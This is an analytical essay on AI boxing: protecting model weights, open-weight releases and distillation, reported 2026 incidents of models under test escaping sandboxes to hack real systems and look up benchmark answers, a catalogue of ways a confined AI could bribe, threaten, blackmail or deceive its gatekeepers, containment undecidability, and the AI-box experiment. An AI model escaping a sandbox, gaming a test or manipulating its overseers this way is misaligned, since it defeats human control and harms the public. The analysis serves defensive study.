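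Two-person approval works well against a lone employee who asks for the file, but it doesn't stop a technician who reads the memory of a machine already running the model, because the technician never makes a request. Hardware protection covers that case by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a chip that outsiders can't easily read. The weights therefore need both protections. Hardware protection also depends on the chip having no serious flaws, and RAND's list includes physical attacks on secure hardware.

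State secrets also leak. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Such organizations can usually lock away their most sensitive material, whereas an AI company has to keep its weights in constant use. Treating weights like state secrets would probably stop many thefts and delay others, but it would not justify confidence that no copy will ever get out. Delay is still valuable because old models quickly lose their commercial value.

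One commenter on Habryka's post suggested that weak security might have two benefits. It might discourage companies from racing, since a developer would hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that competitors could steal. Other governments could also use stolen weights to check whether a secretly developed model threatened them, though the commenter called this a terrible substitute for proper auditing. It is also risky, because anyone who steals the weights to inspect them can run the model.

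### How AI-assisted hacking raises the standard

RAND defined its attackers partly by how many skilled people they have, and AI makes that measure less reliable. If AI agents can do the work of experienced hackers, a criminal group of ten may be able to carry out an operation that took a hundred people in 2024. Defenses that met SL3 that year might then fail against the criminals they were meant to stop. RAND noted that its scores described what was feasible at the time and might change substantially.

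Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers had misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found that AI was letting attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. It found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against hacking.

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. But in its August document, Anthropic expected weights to become harder to protect, because models are improving faster than defenses and developers keep adding computers from providers whose security varies. It also said that as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation (training a model on another's outputs) more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A thief could then use the stolen model to break into another company.

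## When developers open the box themselves

Copied weights can defeat boxing without any theft or leak, because some developers publish their weights on purpose. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on a public download page on November 4, 2026, and anyone with enough accelerators can run the model. Companies that keep their weights private still connect their models to the internet, because a model that can act is more useful than one that only answers questions. Developers make both decisions for ordinary commercial reasons, without an AI having to persuade them.

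### Why companies publish weights

Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run short of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines and serve the people Moonshot had turned away. The license requires the largest of those companies to negotiate terms with Moonshot, so Moonshot did not have to give up all the income.

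*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Firefox maker Mozilla, also makes a broader case for openness, with an emphasis on ownership. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, even with no signal. Mozilla also worries that a few companies could come to control access to AI, as one company once tried to do with the web.

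*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that organizations can use an open-weight model without sending their data to its developer, and that the developer can't later change the model or take it away. Some safety research requires the weights. Open models are also cheaper. One long run on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The two models got equally far.

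Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organizations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. At least one incident supports this. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

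Critics' main objection is that publication is permanent. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Some open models also refuse very little even before anyone alters them. When the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

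GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was little better. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a similar interest and warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Moonshot and Mozilla have interests on the other side.

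Mozilla's most appealing examples involve specialized models, such as a phone app that recognizes cassava disease, and publishing those adds little danger. The arguments about price, privacy and research do apply to the largest models, but so does the objection that nobody can take a release back. Most of the disagreement is therefore about a small number of very capable models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

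A published model weakens other companies' boxes only if it can do roughly what their models can. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model 29 days later, on December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

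The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a box, because it measures how long someone had to wait to download a model as capable as Fable 5.1. The true delay may be longer, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Open models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The average gap in general ability was about four months as of May, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings.

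AISI's estimate from July 2026 was a little lower, at four to seven months. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. The gap on AISI's tests had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year.

These figures depend a lot on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can prepare a model for a public test, knowingly or not. The 64-day figure may therefore understate how far K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models.

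The gap between open and closed models may never close completely. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. But an open model that is always a few months behind still gains every ability the closed models had a few months earlier.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

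Moonshot tried to make its release less dangerous by removing hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not publishing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI that generates malware, so Moonshot may also have been thinking of its own government.

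On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 percent. Constantin reported that K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. The cuts took away fewer than ten of the roughly 57 points the new model would have gained over K3. This makes sense because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. A developer that wants a very good programming model will find it hard to avoid making a fairly good hacking model.

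By its own standard, Moonshot still met its aim. Another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had already scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro did not exceed the best hacking ability available in open models. This standard is weak because it depends on what other companies have published. Each time a developer releases a model that is slightly better at hacking, the next developer can match it and still meet the standard.

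### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still reproduce part of what it does by distillation. The stronger model is usually called the teacher, and the model that learns from it the student. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The student's developer pays for access to the teacher and writes many questions that cover the skills it wants.
2. The teacher answers, often with its working written out, and the developer saves each question with its answer.
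3. The developer discards bad answers. Code is easy to check, for example, because the developer can run it.
4. The student reads each question and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely.
5. The developer tests the student, finds where it is still weak, and writes more questions about those subjects.

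The fourth step uses the same measure of error as ordinary training on text:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives that token a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the error falls to about 0.5. Repeating these adjustments over many millions of tokens teaches the student to continue text much as the teacher would.

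The copy is only partial, because the student learns from what the teacher wrote rather than from its weights, and it may do badly on subjects that the questions left out. The developer also needs a fairly capable model to start with, because a weak student can pick up the teacher's confident tone without being able to solve the problems.

Distillation gets around most of the defenses that protect the weights. A million answers of a thousand tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, while K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. A cap of 10 megabits per second would stretch a theft of K3's weights to two weeks, but the answers would get through in less than an hour. They would also look like normal business, because the company sells answers, so in Lampson's terms they leave through the legitimate channel. Even the answers of an oracle, which only answers questions, could be used to train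 another model if its owners released enough of them.

A capable student model poses almost as great a risk of misuse as a stolen copy of the teacher's weights. The comparison is weaker when the concern is a particular system with its own goals. Training a student on the teacher's answers produces a different model and does not release the teacher, though the student might pick up some of the teacher's habits.

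In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling leading American models, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Townsend describes distillation as an "attack" that captures a model's outputs to train a different one. A developer can do all of this as a paying customer, without the break-in that the word "attack" suggests.

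It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models' progress, and the evidence from hacking tests is mixed. In a joint assessment by UK and US government testers in July, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 achieved none. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the difference. This is plausible because American companies block many of their models' answers about hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have little hacking material to learn from.

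GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits is harder to explain by distillation. The model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so Zhipu would have had trouble distilling it directly. Zhipu may have learned from other closed models, but it probably developed much of this ability itself.

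### Why companies connect their models

Most early writing about boxing assumed that the AI would start out isolated and that somebody would have to decide to connect it. Companies now sell models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only describing how to do them. An agent that books a trip needs access to the web, a payment method and probably the customer's email account. An agent that repairs a program needs to read and change the program's files and run the code.

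Moonshot AI advertises K3.1 Pro's ability to combine game engines with web search, and sells a browser extension and an interface for connecting its models to customers' own software. In one of the company's tests, K3.1 Pro worked through 167 assignments to build and improve a simulation of a person walking. This would have been impractical if an engineer had to carry every file to and from an isolated machine.

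Supervision takes time too. If an agent takes 500 small steps to repair a program and an engineer spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals alone take nearly three hours. The engineer might have fixed the program without help in that time. Customers therefore have a strong reason to let agents act without asking, and a company whose agents constantly stop for permission will lose customers to one whose agents don't.

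This also changes who the gatekeepers are. In the locked-room example, one engineer decided whether to plug in the cable. With a commercial agent, every customer can widen its access by linking another account. Customers do this every day, and most have no training in AI safety. Developers still partly contain the agent with filters, monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where it can run programs without affecting anything outside.

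AI companies also connect agents to their own systems. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

### The July 2026 test incidents

Developers still try to isolate models mostly during tests, and in July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside. A model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the hack "very weird and unprecedented".

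OpenAI had meant the sandbox to be sealed, but according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. They broke out by technical means rather than through access someone had left open, although people had chosen to rely on a single sandbox to contain a model that was good at hacking.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Human error played a much larger part in these incidents than in OpenAI's case. An outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake. The models lacked their usual safeguards against hacking because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, and one invented target happened to share its name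 with a real website.

Anthropic blamed both the mistake in the set-up and the models' behavior. Its preliminary finding was that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to solve the exercise. Closing the connection would have stopped even a reckless model, but a more cautious model would have stopped by itself when it noticed the connection.

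Anthropic's account mentions no loss of weights, and none is publicly known from the attack on Hugging Face. Tests of this kind don't normally put the weights at risk, because the model runs on the developer's servers and exchanges text with a separate sandbox that holds the tools and practice targets. These were therefore escapes by access, which people can end by stopping the test.

Other tests have gone wrong in milder ways. Constantin reported that Kimi K3 got out of a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found several faulty sandboxes that models had exploited, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. In a separate British test, staff had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

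Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on a single layer of defense. As a hypothetical example, if one sandbox in a thousand has a connection somebody forgot to close, a company that sets up 3,000 sandboxes has about a 95 percent chance of at least one open connection. If each sandbox also has a second, independent barrier that fails equally rarely, the chance that both barriers fail in at least one sandbox is about 0.3 percent. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check every sandbox before use, and to monitor the model while it works so that they can stop a test that goes out of bounds.

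The company also now counts its own models hacking their way out of its systems as a risk, alongside theft of the weights. To keep weights from being copied out, it reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the systems that hold them and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It did most of this before the July incidents.

### What one developer's box can still protect

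Locking up one company's weights does little to prevent misuse if a comparable model is free elsewhere. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June about the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview. This is true of older models. Criminals have no reason to steal a closed model from last year when they can download a better one, and the company guarding it is mainly protecting its own business.

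The argument was premature for Mythos Preview. In June, the best open-weight hacking model, GLM-5.2, achieved none of the full exploits that leading American models managed in the government tests. According to Fasano and colleagues, an open-weight model with comparable abilities took about five months to appear. In the meantime, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Boxing the model was useful during that time, even though it could not keep the ability scarce permanently.

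How much such a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it, since finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A delay of a few months helps people whose browser updates itself far more than a hospital that replaces its software once a decade.

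The harm from open hacking models is still uncertain. Blanco reported that Lambert noted, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who runs the model on private machines leaves no customer account to trace.

Boxes matter most for models that are more capable than any released model. No open-weight model can yet do the same things, so a theft or an escape would put a new ability into the world. A developer may also box a new model because the developer does not yet know how it will behave. The developer can't learn this from open-weight models, because two models with the same test scores can behave very differently when they find an open network connection.

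## How a confined system might persuade someone to release it

Developers who box a new model to find out how it behaves have to read what it writes, and what they read can influence them. In the strongest form of the persuasion argument, the system talks to many people over a long period, and some of them can widen its access. Each small step they allow, such as letting it send larger files, makes the next one seem more ordinary. They also can't reliably tell good advice from bad on subjects where the system knows more than they do. Because the system needs to succeed only once, with one person, it doesn't have to be able to talk everyone into everything.

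A confined AI may never need to plead for its release. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that AI persuasion will be less like a salesman's pitch than people imagine. In the essay's view, trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, so the main question is whether they notice when something it tells them is off. An engineer who has checked 300 bug reports from a boxed model and found every one correct will probably not spend long checking the next.

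### What the system could say

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) divides manipulation into incentives (bribes or threats), persuasion (giving reasons or exploiting biases) and deception (making false claims or omitting information). Each requires the gatekeeper to believe something different, and some of those beliefs are much easier to produce than others.

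The system might have a sound argument for its release. Suppose engineers have asked it to review the software that runs a regional power grid, and it reports that a fault will cause a blackout tonight unless someone connects the system to the grid to make repairs. The gatekeeper has to believe that the fault is real, that no person could fix it in time, and that the system will do nothing else with the connection. If all three are true, the gatekeeper probably ought to connect it. Another engineer can check the first claim and perhaps the second, but the developer was still using the box to find out whether the third is true.

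For an offer to work, the gatekeeper only has to think the reward is worth releasing the system for. The system could promise a cure for the gatekeeper's sick daughter, a fortune, or a two-year lead over a rival company. The gatekeeper would have to believe that the system can deliver the reward, and that it still will after its release, when nobody can hold it to the deal. The system could ease doubts about whether it will keep its promise by providing part of the reward in advance, such as a treatment that works for a month.

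A confined system has trouble threatening a gatekeeper because it can't act outside the box. For a threat of revenge to work, the gatekeeper has to believe that someone else will release the system one day and that it will then retaliate. Blackmail is more credible, because a system that has learned an embarrassing secret about one gatekeeper can carry out the threat by telling another. The system could also give a warning, which requires no power over the gatekeeper. It might predict that a rival's AI will escape within a month and that only a free AI could stop it. The gatekeeper would have to believe the prediction, and also that this system is the safer of the two.

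The system might appeal to sympathy by claiming that it suffers in confinement, or that it dies a little every time someone switches it off. For this to work, the gatekeeper has to believe that the system has experiences, that it reports them honestly, and that the right response is to release it, even though better treatment inside the box might be enough. Someone who is upset could easily fail to question that last belief.

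Deceiving someone about what a requested act does requires the least persuasion. For example, the system could give an engineer a short program that opens a network connection, describe it as a test for faulty memory, and ask the engineer to run it. The engineer only has to believe the description, not that the system deserves its freedom, so even someone who has sworn never to release the system could do so by running the program.

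### Repeated attempts

Small chances add up over many conversations, as they do with leaks. If each conversation leads to release with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each conversation independently has a 0.1 percent chance of persuading someone to release the system, the chance that at least one of 1,000 conversations succeeds is about 63 percent. Fifty engineers who each talk to the system four times a day would have 1,000 conversations in a five-day working week.

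If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading any one person per attempt, requiring two people to agree independently lowers the chance of release to one in a million per attempt. Over 1,000 attempts, the total chance is then about 0.1 percent.

| Attempts | One gatekeeper, p = 0.1% | Two independent gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
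| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |

Real gatekeepers are rarely that independent. They are usually colleagues, so once the system has persuaded the first, that person can make the case to the second, who hears it from a friend rather than from a machine under suspicion. If the first gatekeeper persuades the second one time in five, the chance of success per attempt is 0.02 percent, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts rises from 0.1 percent to about 18 percent. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on LessWrong, mentions this shortcut, in which an AI persuades a convincing person to help it.

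The outcomes of different conversations can also be correlated in a way that lowers the risk. Suppose that one person in a thousand would always give in and everybody else would always refuse. The risk from a thousand conversations with a single gatekeeper is then only 0.1 percent, because someone who refuses once will always refuse. It rises to the full 63 percent if each conversation is with a different gatekeeper. Real people are somewhere in between, since illness or a quarrel with the boss can make a normally firm person easier to persuade. Still, a developer probably gains more by reducing the number of gatekeepers than by limiting how often each one talks to the system.

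The formula also assumes that failed attempts carry no risk for the system. But a gatekeeper may recognize and report an attempt, and the developer may then shut the system down. If each failure has a 1 percent chance of leading to a shutdown, the system's chance of escaping is about 9 percent, however long the conversations continue. If each failure has a 10 percent chance, it falls to about 1 percent. Training staff to report odd requests therefore helps a lot, even if they miss most of them. It helps less against deception, because a deceptive request looks like ordinary work.

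### Does more intelligence bring more persuasion?

Super-persuasion is a hypothetical ability to convince most people of almost anything in a single conversation. The case for it usually starts from intelligence. *Thinking inside the box*, for example, argues that there is no strong reason to treat human intelligence as the upper limit for AI. The same may be true of persuasion. Some salespeople, preachers and cult leaders are far more persuasive than average, though each succeeds only with certain people. A system that could imitate all of them, and pick the right one for each listener, would be more persuasive than any of them. It would also never get tired or lose its temper.

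A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that a system able to predict a person's reactions accurately enough could test many arguments against its predictions and use the one that works best. This is more plausible if the target is a politician with decades of published interviews than if it is an engineer at a terminal. A boxed system may have almost no information about its gatekeeper beyond what the gatekeeper types, so a developer can make prediction harder by keeping names and personal details out of the conversation.

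Other comments on the essay give reasons to expect a limit to how persuasive a system could become. Persuasion, unlike mathematics, has long helped people survive and reproduce, so evolution may have left less room for improvement. The same words also have a different effect coming from a large, frightening man, a small child or a machine. A system that can produce voices and video could overcome some of this, but a developer can limit a boxed system to plain text.

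Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think people are already close to the limit of performance at this task, because much of the outcome depends on chance. They also note that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually have little or nothing to lose. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat even champion debaters at changing opinions, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. AI can therefore change what people do as well as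 what they think. But many people give to charity willingly, so the fundraising result is weak evidence about persuading them to act against their own interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their self-interest could be right, and a gatekeeper might still release the system. Releasing it isn't necessarily against the gatekeeper's self-interest, because the harm may fall mostly on the employer or the public. The system could offer money to make release profitable for the gatekeeper, or deceive the gatekeeper into thinking release is harmless. Their argument is strongest against persuasion through threats or cult-like devotion, where people knowingly give up something they value.

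People can also protect themselves without winning the argument. They can refuse to listen, although a gatekeeper whose job is to read the system's answers can't do this for long. They can distrust the system and discount whatever it says about its own release. This is sensible, but a gatekeeper who distrusts all of the system's answers can use only those that someone else can check.

Rules are probably the best protection. A bank clerk who believes a customer's sad story still can't open the vault before nine o'clock. Similarly, if a gatekeeper firmly follows a rule never to connect the system, offers, threats and appeals to sympathy won't work, because the gatekeeper's beliefs no longer decide what happens. The gatekeeper must also refuse when the argument is sound, so the blackout in the power-grid example would go ahead. The rule helps less against deception, since the engineer running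 the supposed memory test doesn't realize that it applies. A better rule would forbid running the system's programs outside a second sandbox.

*Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be vastly more persuasive than people. Its author points to revolutionaries and dictators who gained control of whole countries with only human abilities, and suggests that an AI could back several human allies at once and concentrate on those who made progress. A friend objected that people, unlike software, notice new tricks and resist them. The author replied that an AI could fail for years and still seize an opportunity when one came, as Lenin did. This strategy works for a chatbot that can choose among millions of users. A boxed system can talk only to the people its developer assigns, and it may not find a suitable ally if there are only three.

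Greater intelligence probably makes a system somewhat more persuasive, but nobody has shown that it makes a system able to persuade everyone. The argument against boxing does not depend on that ability. A system with ordinary skill at lying and many gatekeepers could be more dangerous than a brilliant one that talks to two cautious people under a strict rule.

### Oracles, short answers and committees

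An oracle like those Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied has few direct ways of causing harm, and a request for network access would look suspicious, because answering questions shouldn't require it. But it can use all five approaches in ordinary written answers. For example, it can put an offer or a warning in its reply to a chemistry question. An oracle may also have reasons to seek more access, because extra computing power would help it answer better.

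A stricter design limits the length of the answers. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Yampolskiy's proposal to allow only yes-or-no questions as a defense against social engineering. Each answer then carries one bit. Twenty answers carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages, while a single 300-word reply carries very roughly 1,500 bits. A system that can only answer yes or no can't describe its suffering or offer a deal. It would have to spell out a plea over many questions, in a code that the gatekeeper had somehow agreed to read.

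Some experimental evidence supports limiting the length of an AI's messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practiced against it but was still as persuasive as they were. A limit of about 50 words is therefore far too loose for a confined AI. Allowing only yes-or-no answers would be much more restrictive, but the AI could still lie. If an engineer asks whether a program is safe to run, a false yes could be enough to get it run.

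Bostrom suggested a partial defense against lies. The developer builds several oracles that differ slightly in code and knowledge, and shows people an answer only if they all agree. This works best with short answers, since two systems will rarely write the same paragraph. The oracles also need to be independent, just as a pair of gatekeepers does, because oracles with similar training may share the same mistakes or the same reasons to mislead.

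Requiring a committee to approve release makes it harder for much the same reason that two-person approval makes it harder to copy weights. The benefit depends on the members deciding independently. A developer could have each member read a different conversation and vote before any discussion. It could also include a member who never reads the system's words and decides only whether the request meets written conditions. That member would be almost immune to persuasion by the system, but couldn't recognize a good reason that the conditions don't cover.

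The developer can also separate the people who talk to the system from the people who can release it. One team asks the questions, and another controls the connections and never sees the answers. The system then has to persuade someone on the first team, who must in turn persuade someone on the second. The second team can make this even harder by refusing every request that began in a conversation with the system. But the first team can still act on the system's advice outside the room, as the people in Bostrom's blueprint example did.

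### What a narrower channel costs

Chalmers pointed out that a completely sealed box is useless, and each of these fixes makes the system somewhat less useful. A drug company that can ask only yes-or-no questions has to think of every candidate molecule itself and ask about each one. If the system could give full written answers, the company could ask it to design a molecule. The system's own ideas are its most useful output, but they are also the hardest for people to check.

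The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of how much harm it can do. If a government asks a boxed system whether a missile warning is real, a single wrong bit could start a war. The danger depends on what people do because of the answer, and people will want to use a very capable system for important decisions. A narrow channel prevents persuasion fairly well, but it can't make unchecked advice safe to act on.

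Some questions avoid much of this trade-off. If a developer asks the system for a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small separate program that can't be persuaded can check every step, and the developer can discard everything else the system writes. People still have to make sure they stated the right theorem and that the checker has no exploitable flaw, but they don't have to trust the system. This works less well for a medicine, which has to be tested on patients, and hardly at all for advice on foreign policy.

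### What Alfonseca and colleagues proved

A gatekeeper who can't judge the system's arguments might prefer to use a program that inspects the system and reports whether it is safe to release. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such program can be right about every system. Their proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

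The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. Given any program R and input D, it always reports correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise does not.
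4. The checker's report on the new program would reveal whether T stops. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect checker.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single procedure can solve every case.

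The proof is correct, but it uses "containment" in an unusual sense. A machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed system fails this definition even if nothing ever gets out, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves a few programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. Such a checker would block many safe programs, making the system less useful, as any narrow channel does.

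*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), similarly objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent system must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to.

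Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software behaves as intended, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could handle a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty, because such a machine needs the whole state of the world as its input. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A boxed system also doesn't have to receive the whole state of the world, because its developer chooses what to show it.

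In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. They softened the claim in the 2021 version, which refers to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods could at best leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. No real box has ever had a zero error rate, since locks fail and guards fall asleep. An error rate of one in a billion would be consistent with the theorem and acceptable to almost any safety engineer.

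Later work on undecidability has the same limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier can certify safe behavior over the full range of possible inputs. It also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it within a given formal framework. But a box can restrict the inputs. If it accepts only questions of up to 1,000 characters and stops the program after an hour, the number of possible cases is finite, so undecidability is no longer the obstacle, although there are still far too many cases for anyone to test them all.

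Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose that developers build models from operations already proven to be aligned and guarantee that every run ends after a finite number of steps. Developers don't make today's large language models this way. They train a model first and then study the result, which is closer to inspecting an unknown program than to designing a predictable one.

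CSER accepts that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, even when foreseeing them is mathematically possible. For a gatekeeper, this problem is more pressing than the halting problem, which no research will change. Better tests and a better understanding of how models work could make these consequences easier to foresee.

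## The AI-box experiment

A gatekeeper who can't judge a system's arguments could refuse them all. In 2002 several people who discussed AI on mailing lists were sure they could do this, and Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged them to prove it. In his role-play, the AI-box experiment, one person plays a boxed AI and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk by text chat until the gatekeeper releases the AI, or stops talking after an agreed minimum time. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, and both gatekeepers released him.

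Yudkowsky (2002) announced the games in *AI-Box Experiments* with a dialogue he expected readers to recognize. One speaker suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they feel sure it is safe. The other replies that this might hold a fairly stupid AI, but that a "transhuman" AI, which thinks faster and better than people do, would make its programmers want to release it. The first speaker can't imagine any words that would do this, since a gatekeeper can always say no. The second then offers to play the AI for at least two hours and to pay the first speaker $10 for holding out.

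A critic on the list called the idea ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say to change their minds, and that he wanted to show they were wrong. The game has the modest aim of testing whether people who are certain they would refuse can rely on that certainty. It doesn't measure how often a real AI would talk its way out.

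### The rules

For the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol afterward and said he had followed the AI player's part of it in those games.

The protocol on Yudkowsky's website bans real-world bribes and threats. The fictional AI can promise the gatekeeper anything, but the person playing it can't offer $100 after the game or hire thugs. The gatekeeper must also release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to an unrelated question doesn't count. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint or a restricted internet connection doesn't count either, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape.

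The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, and may not ignore the screen or threaten to destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. Otherwise, the gatekeeper can resist with good logic, bad logic or stubbornness, can drop out of character, and has the final say in disputes about the rules.

Within the role-play, the AI player decides the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't then say that the cure killed the patients. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that a week has passed. The gatekeeper has both the authority and the power to release the AI, and must decide without consulting a committee or friends.

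Both players keep the conversation secret unless they agree to reveal it. In another reply to the list, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they would have held out. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a joke about the password that gives complete control of a computer.

### Yudkowsky's five games

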